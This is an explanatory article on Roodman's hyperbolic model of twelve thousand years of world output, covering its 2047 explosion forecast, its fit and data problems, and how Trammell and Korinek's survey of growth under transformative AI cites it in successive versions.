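# Roodman's hyperbolic growth model in Trammell and Korinek's survey of economic growth under transformative AI

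## Hyperbolic growth, Roodman's model and the survey

"Economic Growth under Transformative AI", by the economists Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek, surveys what growth theory implies if artificial intelligence comes to do most or all human work. They gather published models and work out what each implies for output, wages and the labor share (the share of total income paid to workers), but they don't make a forecast. Trammell began the survey at the Global Priorities Institute (GPI) in Oxford and has since moved to Stanford. Korinek teaches at the University of Virginia and has also modeled the years up to 2030 for the Anthropic Institute in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026).

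Most of that is theory. For the long historical record, the survey draws on the work of David Roodman. In 2020, as a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), he fitted a statistical model to twelve thousand years of world output.

The survey exists in four versions. The GPI version, Trammell and Korinek (2020), *Economic growth under transformative AI*, is dated October 2020 on its cover, but the text inside a later copy is dated February 3, 2023. The 2023 NBER version, Trammell and Korinek (2023), *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, was published that October as a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper. For the 2025 revision, released that September under the same working-paper number, Trammell and Korinek rewrote the paper for economists and cut much of the introductory explanation. The 2026 article is in volume 18 of the *Annual Review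 of Economics*.

The survey's use of Roodman's work changes between versions. The GPI version uses it as an example of a forecast that extrapolates from the distant past, and the 2023 NBER version uses it as a source of data. The 2025 revision and the 2026 article treat the past acceleration of growth as something a growth model explains.

### Kinds of growth

A quantity grows exponentially when its percentage growth rate stays the same, so that it doubles at fixed intervals. An economy growing at 3 percent a year doubles about every 23 years. Growth is superexponential when the percentage rate rises over time. Hyperbolic growth is a special case in which the rate rises with a power of the quantity's level, so the curve reaches infinity at a finite date.

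Economists usually treat exponential growth as normal, and the record of industrial economies supports this view. In 1957 Nicholas Kaldor observed that output per person grows at a roughly constant rate over the long run and that the labor share also stays roughly constant. These regularities are now called the Kaldor facts. Trammell and Korinek write that labor productivity in the developed world has grown by about 2 percent a year since the Industrial Revolution, but they call constant growth a recent anomaly compared with earlier history.

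The GPI version distinguishes two ways AI might permanently break the pattern, using terms adapted from Philippe Aghion and colleagues. In a Type I growth explosion, the growth rate rises without bound, but output stays finite at every date. Machines that build machines and get steadily better at it would produce this kind of growth. In a Type II growth explosion, output becomes infinite in finite time, as in hyperbolic growth.

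Trammell and Korinek show how the second kind arises with a small example. Let the level of technology be x, and suppose that its growth rate is equal to x. Suppose also that x doubles during the first period. The growth rate has then doubled as well, so the next doubling takes only half a period, the one after that a quarter, and so on. The doublings never stop, but the time they need adds up to

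1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 2,

and at t = 2 the curve goes vertical. The exact solution is x = 1/(2 − t), which gives 0.5 at the start, 1 after one period, 2 after one and a half, and no value at all at t = 2.

No one involved expects output to become infinite. Trammell and Korinek point out in the GPI version that basic physics rules this out, along with endless exponential growth. They consider the relevant possibility to be that an economy follows a hyperbolic curve for a while, until land, energy or some other input that has not recently been scarce begins to limit growth.

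### Roodman's data and equation

Gross world product (GWP) is the inflation-adjusted value of everything the world economy produces in a year. Roodman's series starts in 10,000 BCE at $1.6 billion in 1990 dollars, based on 4 million people living on $400 each, a conventional figure for bare subsistence. It ends in 2019 at $73.6 trillion. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020) relies on a historical atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones for most of the earlier population figures, and on the economic historian Angus Maddison for income per person. The early numbers are rough, and Roodman gave the oldest about a third of the weight of the newest.

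Growth plainly sped up over this span. After 1 CE the world economy took nearly eleven centuries to double; the doubling that ended in 2019 took nineteen years. To describe the pattern Roodman used a power law:

growth rate of Y = s × Y^B

Here Y is GWP, s is a constant that sets the pace, and the exponent B governs how strongly growth depends on size. If B is zero, the growth rate never changes and the economy grows exponentially. If B is above zero, growth is hyperbolic. (The survey's example is the case B = 1.) Solved for Y, the equation becomes

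Y = [sB(T − t)]^(−1/B),

where T is the date at which the curve goes vertical. On a chart with logarithmic scales, whose horizontal axis counts the years left until T, this is a straight line. In a plain-language essay on the work, Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, drew such a chart with T set at 2047. The data lie so close to the line that the agricultural and industrial revolutions look like ripples. Logarithmic scales do shrink large misses, however, so the chart alone proves less than it seems to.

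The equation is older than the GWP series. In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster, with Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, applied it to two thousand years of world population. They began from the fact that exponential growth requires no contact between people. Two separate populations that each grow at 2 percent also grow at 2 percent when counted together. But people compete for resources and copy each other's inventions, so the growth rate may well depend on population size. The fitted curve reached infinity on Friday, November 13, 2026, a "doomsday" that they evidently chose as a joke.

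That Friday has now passed, but the formula had failed long before. World population growth peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and had halved by the time Roodman wrote. He took this as a lesson in humility, but noted that growth in total output had slowed much less than population growth.

### Adding chance

A smooth curve cannot represent shocks such as the Black Death or the world wars. Roodman wanted a model in which an early plague or invention could change the economy's whole later path. He also needed a consistent way to handle uneven gaps between observations, since the first two in his series are 5,000 years apart and the last two are nine years apart. The usual method, which adds one random error to each observation, is inconsistent because applying its model of five-year growth twice does not give its model of ten-year growth. He also hoped that randomness would soften the paradox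 by making an infinite economy possible but not certain.

The tool he chose is stochastic calculus, which adds a random push at every instant to an otherwise smooth path. In full, Roodman's equation is

dY = (sY^(1+B) + δY) dt + σ√(Y × Y^(1+B)) dW.

The first term is the power law again and represents output that people reinvest in the sources of further output. The second term, in which δ is usually negative, represents depreciation, as things wear out and knowledge is lost. In the last term, dW is the random push and σ sets its strength.

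The square root is there for convenience, because it lets the substitution X = Y^(−B) turn the equation into a process that financial economists already use, with known formulas for the probability of every outcome. An infinite Y corresponds to X = 0, so the economy explodes if X ever hits zero. But the square root also makes the same exponent B shape both the trend and the shocks, and Roodman warned that the model may misjudge the randomness of history as a result.

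He then fitted the four unknowns by maximum likelihood. For any choice of s, B, δ and σ, the formulas give the probability of the GWP of 1600 given that of 1500, and likewise for each later step. The method picks the values that make the whole observed sequence most probable. In the version he mildly preferred, the data begin in 10,000 BCE and include one observation per decade after 1950, plus 2019. He left out earlier figures partly because they are so conjectural and partly because human language is only about 40,000 to 50,000 years old. Language lets an idea spread faster than the descendants of the person who had it. To check the method, he ran it on simulated histories. Its estimates of B had a standard deviation of 0.05, compared with 0.136 for the least-squares method that Michael Kremer applied to population in 1993.

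### Estimates and the year 2047

Roodman's preferred estimate of B is 0.552, with a standard error of 0.049. A tenfold rise in GWP therefore multiplies the growth rate by 10^0.552, or about 3.6. The table below lists four dates, with GWP roughly ten times larger at each date than at the one before. The third column gives the growth rate calculated from the power law using Roodman's estimates of s and B, and the last column gives average growth in his series around the same time.

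| Date | GWP (1990 dollars) | Annual growth under the power law | Annual growth in the series |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 CE | $78 billion | 0.16% | 0.04% (1–1000) |
| 1820 | $741 billion | 0.56% | 0.8% (1820–1870) |
| 1957 | $7.4 trillion | 2.0% | 4.7% (1950–1960) |
| 2019 | $73.6 trillion | 7.1% | 3.6% (2010–2019) |

The last row shows why the model projects an explosion so soon. The equation calculates the growth rate from the size of the economy alone, and for an economy of 2019's size it gives about 7 percent, twice the actual rate. Under a power law, the time left is 1 divided by the product of B and the growth rate. Here that is about 25 years, which puts the explosion in the mid-2040s. With the random term included, the median year of explosion is 2047.

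Roodman attached a 95 percent confidence range of plus or minus 16 years to that date. The range describes how precisely the data pin down the median. It does not allow for the chance that the equation itself is wrong. The same goes for his most startling figure, the probability that an economy starting from 2019's GWP never explodes: 1 in 10^69. (Some stored copies of the essay have lost the superscript and print "1069".)

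So the randomness did not soften the paradox at all, because the model has only two long-run outcomes, explosion and decay. Depreciation outweighs reinvestment only in a very small economy, below a threshold that Roodman estimated, with a wide margin of error, at $69 million a year. GWP in 2019 was about a million times that. Explosion was still close to certain from a starting point of 10,000 BCE, when the economy was far closer to the threshold, but its timing was less predictable, with a median year of 1527.

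Other choices of data change the predicted explosion date but still produce one. Including the earlier figures, or annual data after 1950, gives medians between 2041 and 2073. Scaling the ancient values up or down by their estimated uncertainty changes the date by only three or four years. A simple exponential model does far worse than the power law on every sample. The date is less stable when recent data are left out. When Roodman stopped his preferred series in 2000, the median explosion year was 2031, and adding the next nineteen years of data made it sixteen years later.

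### How well the model fits

When the fitted model is used to simulate histories from 10,000 BCE, actual history stays largely between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulated paths. Roodman's abstract reports this fit, but it is a fairly mild test because he had tuned the model to the same data and the simulated paths spread very widely. Of the twenty paths he plotted, one explodes by 3000 BCE and others have still not exploded by 5000 CE.

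In a harder test, Roodman fitted the model only to the data through 1700, simulated many paths to 1820, and found the percentile at which actual GWP in 1820 fell among them. He repeated this for each observation from 1600 to 2019. If the model were right, the percentiles would be spread evenly from 0 to 100, and each would be unrelated to the one before. Instead, 1820 was at the 95th percentile, 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th, and all four observations since 1990 were low. This means growth was faster in the nineteenth century, and has been slower in recent decades, than the model predicted from earlier data.

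A formal test in the technical paper supports the same conclusion. The percentiles are spread evenly enough to pass the test for uniformity, perhaps only because there are so few of them, but they are clearly not independent of each other (p = 0.007). The recent part of the problem is visible in the raw series without a model. In a hyperbolic economy each doubling of GWP should take less time than the last, but from 1950 on, successive doublings took about 15, 18 and 21 years.

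The model does even worse on income per person. Roodman applied it to GWP per head and to French income per head, and in both cases the median simulated history explodes before 6600 BCE, because the fit has to reproduce a very long flat stretch followed by a sudden rise. This matters for the comparison with the Kaldor facts, which concern output per person. The power law describes growth in total output tolerably well, which for most of history came mainly from population growth.

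### The theory behind the curve

Roodman argues that his projection is more than curve-fitting without a theory, because the power law is a special case of the growth models that economists teach to students. In these models, output is the product of several factors (labor, capital, skills, and technology in the sense of know-how), each raised to a fixed power. This is called the "Cobb-Douglas" form. People consume part of the output and reinvest the rest in the factors, which wear out at fixed rates. With only one factor, the model reduces to the univariate equation above, without its random term.

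Robert Solow's standard model from the 1950s has the same structure but does not explode. In it, labor and technology grow at fixed rates, unaffected by the rest of the economy, and this limits growth in everything else. Roodman removed that restriction and let output be reinvested in every factor. His illustration starts with one unit of each factor and an output of 1. Over a generation, every factor doubles. Doubling labor, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. Reinvestment is now four times as large, so in the next generation each factor gains four units instead of one, going from 2 to 6. Output reaches 6 × 6 = 36, a ninefold increase, compared with fourfold in the first generation.

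This can happen even if ideas are getting harder to find. Roodman measured that difficulty by the percentage change in what a unit of research spending yields when technology advances by 1 percent. In his example, the economy remains unstable as long as this number is above −9, and American research data collected by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues suggest it is about −3. Trammell and Korinek drew a more cautious conclusion from the same line of evidence, that technological growth would slow down with a fixed number of researchers. The conclusions differ because research in Roodman's equations depends on output, which also creates more people, while research in the survey's equation depends on the number of researchers, which need not rise with output.

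Roodman argues that such models produce constant growth only when the modeler sets the growth rate of some factor from outside the model, while acceleration needs no such assumption. This is a fair point about the models, but growth in the leading economies has still been steady over the last two centuries, and he conceded that his own model leaves much of this unexplained.

### Infinity as a sign of instability

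Roodman did not take 2047 as a literal forecast. He thought that a model that runs to infinity has gone beyond the conditions in which it works, and that something it could safely leave out has begun to matter. He named three candidates. Innovations take time to spread, but in the equation they spread instantly; with delays, output would become enormous but never infinite. People also change how much they save and invest when their circumstances change, while the rules for this are fixed in the model. Finally, production uses up energy and natural resources.

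He explored the last of these by adding a stock of natural resources that renews itself slowly and is depleted by economic activity. In the simulation, the extra input at first brings the takeoff forward by about a thousand years, but the booming economy then exhausts the resource and output collapses to zero. The scenario is crude, since nobody in it reacts to the depletion, but it shows that a model can reproduce accelerating growth without predicting that output will rise forever.

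Roodman therefore treated the infinities as evidence of instability. An economy whose growth rate rises with its size tends to move away from any steady path, upward or downward. If the old pattern resumed, he thought AI would be the most plausible cause.

### The 2026 posting

Roodman posted the technical paper on the preprint server arXiv in May 2026 with a new abstract, though the title page is still dated June 15, 2020. The 2020 draft opened with broad questions about the human past and future, and presented the work as the first internally consistent statistical model of world economic history. It also mentioned the poor fit in the nineteenth century and in recent decades, and the possibility that explosion leads to implosion. The new abstract omits these points and contrasts an "inside view", in which world growth settles at 2.5 percent a year or less, with an "outside view" that draws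 only on the historical frequency of changes in growth.

The substance is almost the same. The median year is still 2047, and the data still end in 2019, so the posting is not a new test of the forecast. Cross-references in the June 2020 essay now point to the wrong equations in the paper, which suggests that Roodman rearranged the theoretical part at some stage. The estimated chance of no explosion from a start in 10,000 BCE also differs, at 1 in 100 million in the essay and about 1 in 6 billion in the posted paper.

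## The GPI version: long-run forecasts against the norm of constant growth

In the GPI version, Trammell and Korinek mention Roodman only once, in the conclusion, after more than fifty pages of models. There they discuss why economists have written little about growth explosions, even though many growth models produce one under fairly ordinary assumptions about AI. They attribute this neglect to a habit of the profession and use the long historical record to argue against that habit.

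The cover is dated October 2020, but the text dates from February 2023, so the passage may have been written after the cover date. GPI announced the paper online on February 3, 2021, with an earlier introduction. In that introduction, Trammell and Korinek already wrote that basic physics rules out infinite output, but they did not yet use the labels Type I and Type II, and they outlined seven sections instead of eight. The conclusion may also have changed, so the reference to Roodman is certain only for the 2023 text.

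### The argument in the conclusion

Economists who model growth usually concentrate on cases in which long-run growth is constant. Trammell and Korinek presume that this is because a model with lasting acceleration contradicts the Kaldor facts. Their example is a paper by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, who took AI's potential for explosive growth more seriously than most. Aghion and his coauthors modeled research as a combination of human researchers and capital. They preferred to treat the two as poor substitutes, partly because with good substitutes, accumulating capital alone could make growth explode.

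Over a longer span, constant growth is not the norm. Growth was far slower before the Industrial Revolution, and slower still before people took up farming. Forecasts based on this longer span commonly predict radical increases, ranging from a single jump in the growth rate to a Type II explosion. Trammell and Korinek give two examples. One is Roodman's paper, and the other is *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* by Robin Hanson (1998), an economist at George Mason University, who revised it in 2000. (The Hanson paper that they discuss at length elsewhere in the survey is a different one, from 2001, about machines that can replace workers.)

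Trammell and Korinek say that ignoring such scenarios would be justified if there were a sufficiently compelling theoretical reason to believe that the trend of increasing growth will soon stop for good. They know of no such reason, and the models they survey contain many mechanisms through which automation could speed up growth.

Trammell and Korinek conclude only that economists should not dismiss an explosion. They do not predict one, and they endorse neither Roodman's date nor anyone else's. The objection that output cannot become infinite does not defeat their argument, because the physical limits they acknowledge would eventually stop exponential growth too. These limits therefore give no reason to forecast constant rather than accelerating growth, though they may determine how far either can go.

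### Hanson's growth modes

The two forecasts Trammell and Korinek cite describe the past differently. Roodman fitted one continuous curve, while Hanson divided history into a few long periods, or modes, each with its own constant growth rate. Hanson started with the economic historian Brad De Long's series of world output, replaced its oldest population figures with newer ones based partly on genetic evidence, and obtained 54 data points covering two million years.

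In Hanson's simplest version, world output is the sum of four exponential terms. A fast-growing term can start so small that it has no visible effect for a long time, then overtake the others and determine the growth rate of the whole economy. Hanson preferred a version with three terms and an adjustable degree of substitution between them, which allows transitions to be sudden or gradual. The table gives the estimates from that version, with annual growth rates calculated from the doubling times.

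| Mode | Doubling time | Annual growth | Becomes the largest term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 0.0003% | about 2 million BCE |
| Farming | 909 years | 0.08% | 4856 BCE |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 11.6% | 2020 CE |

Farming grew about 250 times as fast as hunting, and industry about 140 times as fast as farming. Hanson assumed that the next jump in growth rate would be about as large as an earlier one, and so predicted a mode in which the economy doubles every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. In the abstract of a later revision, Hanson wrote that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century, with a doubling time of days.

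The word "weakly" is important because the prediction rests on only three jumps. Two are economic transitions, and the third compares the growth of early human populations with the growth of animal brains over 550 million years. The timing is even less certain. If the industrial mode had ended after the same amount of growth as hunting or farming, the next mode would have arrived in 1976 or 1996. The four-term version's possible dates include 1963, 2032 and 2066.

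Hanson's preferred version also fits the present badly. In his formula, total growth is the average of the two modes' rates when the old and new terms are equal. He put that date at 2020, which implies growth of about 5.5 percent a year, but actual growth in the preceding decade was 3.6 percent. Even with the slow transition to industry that he expected, growth should have been rising.

The argument from history depends most on how each model treats a long period of steady growth. On a hyperbolic curve, growth has to speed up as the economy gets larger, so each decade of steady growth counts against the model. In a sequence of modes, steady growth is normal and is weak evidence about whether another jump is coming. Output also stays finite in each mode, and Roodman pointed out that it would reach infinity only if ever-faster modes followed one another without end.

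Hanson fitted both shapes to his own data. The best hyperbola missed by 10 percent on average and went to infinity in 2004, while the four exponentials missed by 1.8 percent. The exponentials would be expected to fit more closely, because they have eight adjustable parameters and the hyperbola has three.

The choice between the growth curves remains open. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel called it plausible that the Industrial Revolution was a "phase transition", a one-time change of regime, and he saw less reason to expect a growth explosion than others had supposed. In the paper's online discussion, Roodman replied that any curve can be made to fit if one treats every miss as an unexplained error. He also conceded that the data are so poor that elaborate mathematics may add little to a verbal debate.

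### Forecasts with and without economic foundations

Trammell and Korinek write that some long-run forecasts, such as Hanson's, lack economic foundations, which makes it hard to judge whether the forces that sped up growth in the past still operate. Others, such as Kremer's model, rest on an economic mechanism in which a larger population produces more ideas. If that mechanism explains past acceleration, then robots and AI that keep adding to the pool of effective workers or researchers would keep growth accelerating.

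The verdict on Hanson is mostly fair. He suggested, as an explanation, that a new mode may become possible only once the economy reaches a certain size or density, but the equations he fitted don't include this idea. Taken literally, the equations are strange because, as Roodman noted, they imply that every later mode was already growing among our ape-like ancestors. A sector that doubled every 15 years for two million years would have gone through more than 130,000 doublings, so it must have begun immeasurably small.

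Trammell and Korinek do not say which side Roodman falls on. His multi-factor result places him with Kremer, whose work he built on, because it implies that steady growth essentially never occurs once output feeds back into every input. Roodman also showed that when such an economy explodes, all its inputs explode together and each comes to follow roughly the one-variable equation he fitted to GWP, which gives the equation's shape a basis in theory.

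The same theory gives much less support to the date. Roodman simulated two economies that differed only in their initial levels of capital, skills and technology, which he set at 0.03117 in one and 0.03107 in the other. The first exploded around 1800, while the second never escaped poverty. He knew of no way to find the timing in the full model except by simulation, so for the forecast he replaced the interacting inputs with a single variable and random shocks.

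That step also limits what the forecast can contribute to the survey's argument. Trammell and Korinek want to know whether the forces behind past growth still operate. The multi-factor model at least includes those forces, but the fitted equation contains only total output. If one of them weakened, for example because richer families began to have fewer children, the equation would not change.

### Where the burden of proof lies

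Trammell and Korinek ask for a reason to think that the acceleration will soon stop, which assumes that it is still going on. But world growth has slowed since the 1950s, and according to Roodman, output per person in the United States has grown remarkably steadily since 1820, by an average of 1.7 percent a year. A skeptic can therefore point out that the acceleration has already stopped, in which case anyone who predicts renewed acceleration has to give a reason for it.

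The survey does offer one, AI, but it comes from the theoretical models, not the historical record. The record counters the objection that sustained acceleration has never happened, so the Kaldor facts alone cannot justify leaving explosions out of a survey of possibilities, but it does not show how likely an explosion is.

Steady growth is not a secure default either. Tom Davidson, then a colleague of Roodman's, judged in Open Philanthropy's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* (2021) that 120 years of steady growth are not enough to rule out a later increase. Economists do not agree on why growth has been so steady, which makes it hard to say what would end it. Charles Jones has proposed population growth as the most plausible ultimate source. But Roodman observed that population growth in the United States fell from 2.9 percent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 percent in the 2010s.

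Growth could also depart from the norm by slowing down. In *Is Growth Additive?*, Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) found strong evidence across countries and periods that total factor productivity, which is output per unit of all inputs combined, rises by equal amounts instead of equal percentages. A 2-point increase is 2 percent growth when productivity is 100, but only 1 percent when it is 200. If that pattern holds, the alternative to an explosion is a gradual slowdown, and economists would have to justify assuming constant growth as well.

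### The forecast against recent growth

Even if the burden of proof is shared, a forecast needs support, and Roodman's has a poor recent record. Davidson noted in 2021 that the model overpredicts growth in world output for the previous 60 years, and growth in output per person in the leading economies for the previous 120. Its median prediction for growth in 2020 was 7 percent, about twice the recent rate, because the equation predicts growth only from the level of GWP.

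Starting from too high a growth rate has a large effect on the forecast, as a short calculation shows. Under the power law, the growth rate g itself grows at the rate B × g, so its inverse, 1/g, falls by B each year. The time needed to go from a growth rate of g₀ to one of g₁ is therefore

(1/g₀ − 1/g₁) / B.

With Roodman's B of 0.552, growth takes about 20 years to rise from 7 percent to 30 percent, Davidson's threshold for explosive growth. It takes about 46 years from 3.5 percent, roughly the recent world rate, and about 85 years from 2 percent, the rate in the leading economies. The rise is slowest at the beginning, and in Roodman's model that part is already over.

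Davidson obtained similar results with the full model, including its random shocks. In the original version, the median year for growth to reach 30 percent was 2043. When he forced the model to start from 3.5 percent growth in 2020, the median moved to about 2075, and with 2 percent it moved to 2110 or later. He gave the adjusted versions more weight as forecasts but did not claim they were better, since recent decades might have been unusually slow.

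Some independent evidence supports starting from recent values. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, Kurt Lunsford and Kenneth West tested six forecasting models on long annual records from many countries. For variables that tend to return to an average, a very simple model worked reasonably well. It starts from the latest value and lets it drift back toward the average, and the range of outcomes it predicted was about right both 10 and 25 years ahead. They did not test hyperbolic models, but 25 years is nearly as long as the time between Roodman's last observation and his explosion date.

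The shortfall has grown since then. According to the International Monetary Fund, world output shrank by about 3 percent in 2020, grew by more than 6 percent in 2021, and then grew by between 3 and 4 percent a year through 2025. Growth forecasts for 2026 are close to 3 percent, which would make world output a little over 20 percent larger than in 2019. The power law, started from 2019 with Roodman's estimates, implies that output in 2026 would be almost 80 percent larger than in 2019 and growing by nearly 10 percent a year.

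The pandemic explains part of this gap, and a model with random shocks allows for bad years. But the pandemic does not explain why growth was still only about half the predicted rate after the rebound. Restarting the same curve from the 2026 level of output puts the explosion about 23 years away. In 2019 it was about 25 years away, so in seven years it has come only two or three years closer.

These misses weaken the 2047 date much more than the general claim that growth has accelerated over ten thousand years, since a few decades are a small part of that record. But the most recent decades are the most relevant test of a forecast for the next few. Trammell and Korinek could drop the date with little loss to their argument, which depends only on the acceleration.

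### Could the slowdown end?

A defender of the hyperbolic view can reply that growth has fallen behind the curve before and later caught up. The shortfall in the first millennium CE was proportionally larger than today's, yet by the nineteenth century growth was ahead of the curve. Hanson found similar swings in his data, where the main departures from his fitted curve lasted roughly 500 to 1,500 years. Roodman wrote that it is hard to rule out that the steady growth of the industrial era is a temporary, century-scale deviation, though he allowed that it could also be the start of a lasting slowdown.

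The slowdown of the first millennium is a reason not to treat the current one as permanent, but it is a poor guide to when the current one might end, since a lull that long would last far beyond 2047. When growth recovered after the first millennium, extra output still went largely into supporting more people, who could produce more ideas. In rich countries it no longer does, so growth is unlikely to recover the same way unless machines take over the role population growth used to play.

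## The 2023 NBER version: Roodman's data as a precedent

Trammell and Korinek open the 2023 NBER version by arguing against treating constant growth as the norm, using two charts rather than a forecast. The numbers for one chart come from Roodman's paper, and they cite him only in that chart's caption.

### Two charts of output per person

Both charts use a logarithmic scale, on which constant percentage growth appears as a straight line. One shows output per person in the United States since 1820 and is close to straight. The other shows output per person in the world since 1500 and is nearly flat for three centuries before bending upward. The table gives average annual growth calculated from the figures in Roodman's paper, and its middle column corresponds to the world chart.

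| Period | World output per person | Total world output |
|---|---|---|
| 1500–1820 | 0.04% | 0.3% |
| 1820–1870 | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| 1870–1913 | 1.3% | 2.1% |
| 1913–1950 | 0.8% | 1.8% |
| 1950–1973 | 2.9% | 4.9% |
| 1973–2000 | 1.5% | 3.1% |
| 2000–2019 | 2.5% | 3.7% |

Trammell and Korinek conclude that near-constant growth "is not a fact of nature". It has held in certain countries for a certain period, and it may mislead forecasters. They also say that neither chart is a reliable guide to the exact path of growth in the coming decades. They add that if AI proves at least as transformative as the Industrial Revolution, the patterns Kaldor described may no longer hold.

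The charts cover only one of the Kaldor facts. The labor share in the distant past is hard to estimate, but Trammell and Korinek report that it seems to have had no clear long-run trend. There is therefore a historical precedent for a change in growth, but not for the fall of the labor share toward zero that many of the survey's models predict.

### From a trend to a precedent

The conclusion still criticizes economists for concentrating on constant growth, but it no longer cites the long-run forecasts of Roodman and Hanson. It now has one sentence citing the Industrial Revolution as a precedent for a significant change of growth regime. The discussion of long-run forecasts does not appear elsewhere in the survey. Kremer's article and Hanson's paper on growth modes are still in the reference list, but the text never cites them.

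A feedback loop like the one behind Roodman's curve does appear, in a learning-by-doing model adapted from Hanson's 2001 paper on machine intelligence. In this model, production itself generates ideas, so the growth rate of technology is

θ × A^(φ−1) × Y^λ,

where A is technology, Y is output and θ is a constant. The exponent φ describes how existing technology affects further discovery, and λ describes how strongly output contributes. Capital performs a fraction a of all tasks. Growth explodes once a exceeds (1 − φ)/(1 − φ + λ). If λ is 1 and φ is −2, the estimate that Trammell and Korinek quote for research, the threshold is three-quarters of all tasks. They use the model to study automation and do not apply it to the past.

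A precedent is weaker evidence of future acceleration than a hyperbolic trend. If growth had sped up with the size of the economy for twelve thousand years, we would expect it to keep accelerating by default, and we could use the curve to estimate a rough date. One past change in growth regime shows only that such changes can happen. Whether AI will bring another depends on how closely it resembles the cause of the first, which historians still disagree about.

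The precedent also covers fewer of the survey's scenarios. The Industrial Revolution took the leading economies from near-stagnation to fairly steady per-person growth of about 2 percent a year. That resembles the survey's scenario of a lasting step up in the growth rate, but not a Type I or Type II explosion, in which the rate keeps rising.

In exchange, the steady growth of recent decades, which counts against Roodman's curve, does little damage to the argument.

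### Limits of the world chart

Five centuries are too short to establish a trend that supposedly began with farming. A line that is flat and then bends once could be part of a hyperbola, a single jump or a long transition. The bend was also complete by about 1950, and growth in world output per person has since varied between about 1.5 and 3 percent without a clear upward trend.

Roodman's main model describes total output. Between 1500 and 1820 total output rose 2.7-fold, but output per person rose by only 14 percent, because population grew almost as fast as output. Most of the early growth that Roodman modeled is therefore missing from the chart of output per person. Roodman considered his equation less suitable for output per person because people can reinvest output but not a ratio. When he fitted it to that series, the exponent was 1.7, about three times its value for total output,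 and the median explosion year was 2028. That model fits badly, so the chart is not evidence of hyperbolic growth in living standards.

Trammell and Korinek point out that part of the bend comes from countries industrializing at different times. Suppose two countries start with equal output and constant populations. One starts growing at 2 percent a year in 1820 and the other in 1950. Their combined growth rate is 1 percent in 1820 and rises to almost 1.9 percent by 1950, because the growing country makes up more and more of the total. The combined curve bends upward for 130 years, although neither country's growth rate rises after its own takeoff.

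This effect cannot explain the whole bend. Roodman's table also has a series for France, where output per person rose only 7 percent between 1500 and 1820 but by 2019 had reached about 21 times its 1820 level. A change of regime is therefore visible within a single country, which is enough to establish the precedent.

### Where the early figures come from

The world chart uses Maddison's estimates of income, which are rough but good enough for this purpose. If income per person in 1500 were only half of Maddison's figure, growth from 1500 to 1820 would average about 0.26 percent a year instead of 0.04 percent, still far below the modern rate.

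The older data, which the chart leaves out, are much weaker. Published estimates of early world population rarely differ by more than 30 percent, but Roodman notes that researchers copied and adjusted one another's numbers, so the agreement is little evidence of accuracy. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Ben Garfinkel, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, wrote that Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE came, as far as he could tell, from one speculative paragraph in a much older book. Kremer and Roodman both took their figures for this period from McEvedy and Jones's atlas.

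Income is even harder to estimate. Before 1500, Maddison gives world averages only for 1 and 1000 CE, and Roodman filled the gaps by assuming that income rose and fell with population. This assumption gives a doubtful result for the Black Death. Historians think average income in Europe rose after the plague, but in Roodman's series world income per person falls from $551 in 1300 to $541 in 1400. Other methods can reverse the direction of change. Over the first millennium CE, Maddison's estimates fall from $467 to $453, while De Long's method gives a rise from $404 to $494.

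The assumption that people lived on $400 a year in 10,000 BCE has a limited effect on the growth of total output, because most of that growth comes from population. Between 10,000 BCE and 1700 CE, population in the series grows about 150-fold and income per person only 1.6-fold. Total output therefore grows roughly 250-fold, and doubling or halving the $400 would change that figure by a factor of two. But the assumption builds low and nearly flat early incomes into the series, so the series can't be used as evidence that living standards stagnated.

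Errors in population are more serious. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, who defended continuous acceleration in the discussion of Garfinkel's post, acknowledged that the apparent speed-up after 1 CE depends heavily on one uncertain number. In Roodman's table, world population grows by an average of 0.037 percent a year from 10,000 BCE to 1 CE and by 0.064 percent from then to 1500. If the true population in 1 CE was 50 percent larger than the table says, the two rates become 0.041 and 0.037 percent, and the acceleration disappears. That error is well within the 75 percent margin that Roodman used for that date.

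Roodman's check for data errors does not settle this, because it scaled all the old values together and did not test what happens if a single important value is wrong. The contrast between the last two centuries and everything before them still holds, but it is uncertain whether growth sped up steadily between the beginning of farming and 1500.

### A smooth curve or a few jumps

Garfinkel based his argument on this uncertainty. In his 2020 post, he compared a hyperbolic trend with the view that growth changed in a few distinct transitions. He fitted a power law, whose exponent b plays the same role as Roodman's B, to population data starting in 10,000 BCE. With data up to 1700, the confidence interval for b ran from about −0.2 to 0.5, so the premodern data could not rule out constant growth (b = 0).

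Giving longer intervals more weight made b significantly positive, but this result depended mostly on one observation covering 10,000 to 5000 BCE. Including the modern period also makes b positive, but Garfinkel showed that this is weak evidence, because an invented history with no growth before 1700 and steady 2 percent growth afterward would also give a positive b.

Garfinkel also looked at archaeological studies that estimate past populations from the number of radiocarbon-dated remains, such as charcoal and human bones. Many show a sharp surge, which researchers often attribute to intensive farming, followed by a flat or falling population. This pattern looks more like a series of jumps than a smooth curve. But he relied on published graphs without analyzing the data himself, and he estimated about a one in three chance that such data are essentially uninformative.

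His historical arguments concern the Industrial Revolution. If more people mean more ideas, it is odd that the revolution began in Britain rather than China, which had about 30 times as many people. Premodern economies were also limited by their reliance on plants for almost all their energy, as food, fodder or firewood, until fossil fuels removed that limit.

Roodman objected that Garfinkel had focused on b = 1, the value Kremer found, although any positive value eventually leads to infinity. Garfinkel agreed that b > 0 was the more important question. This weakens Garfinkel's case somewhat, because the upper end of his interval is close to Roodman's estimate of 0.55. The premodern data are too imprecise to rule out either constant growth or fairly strong acceleration.

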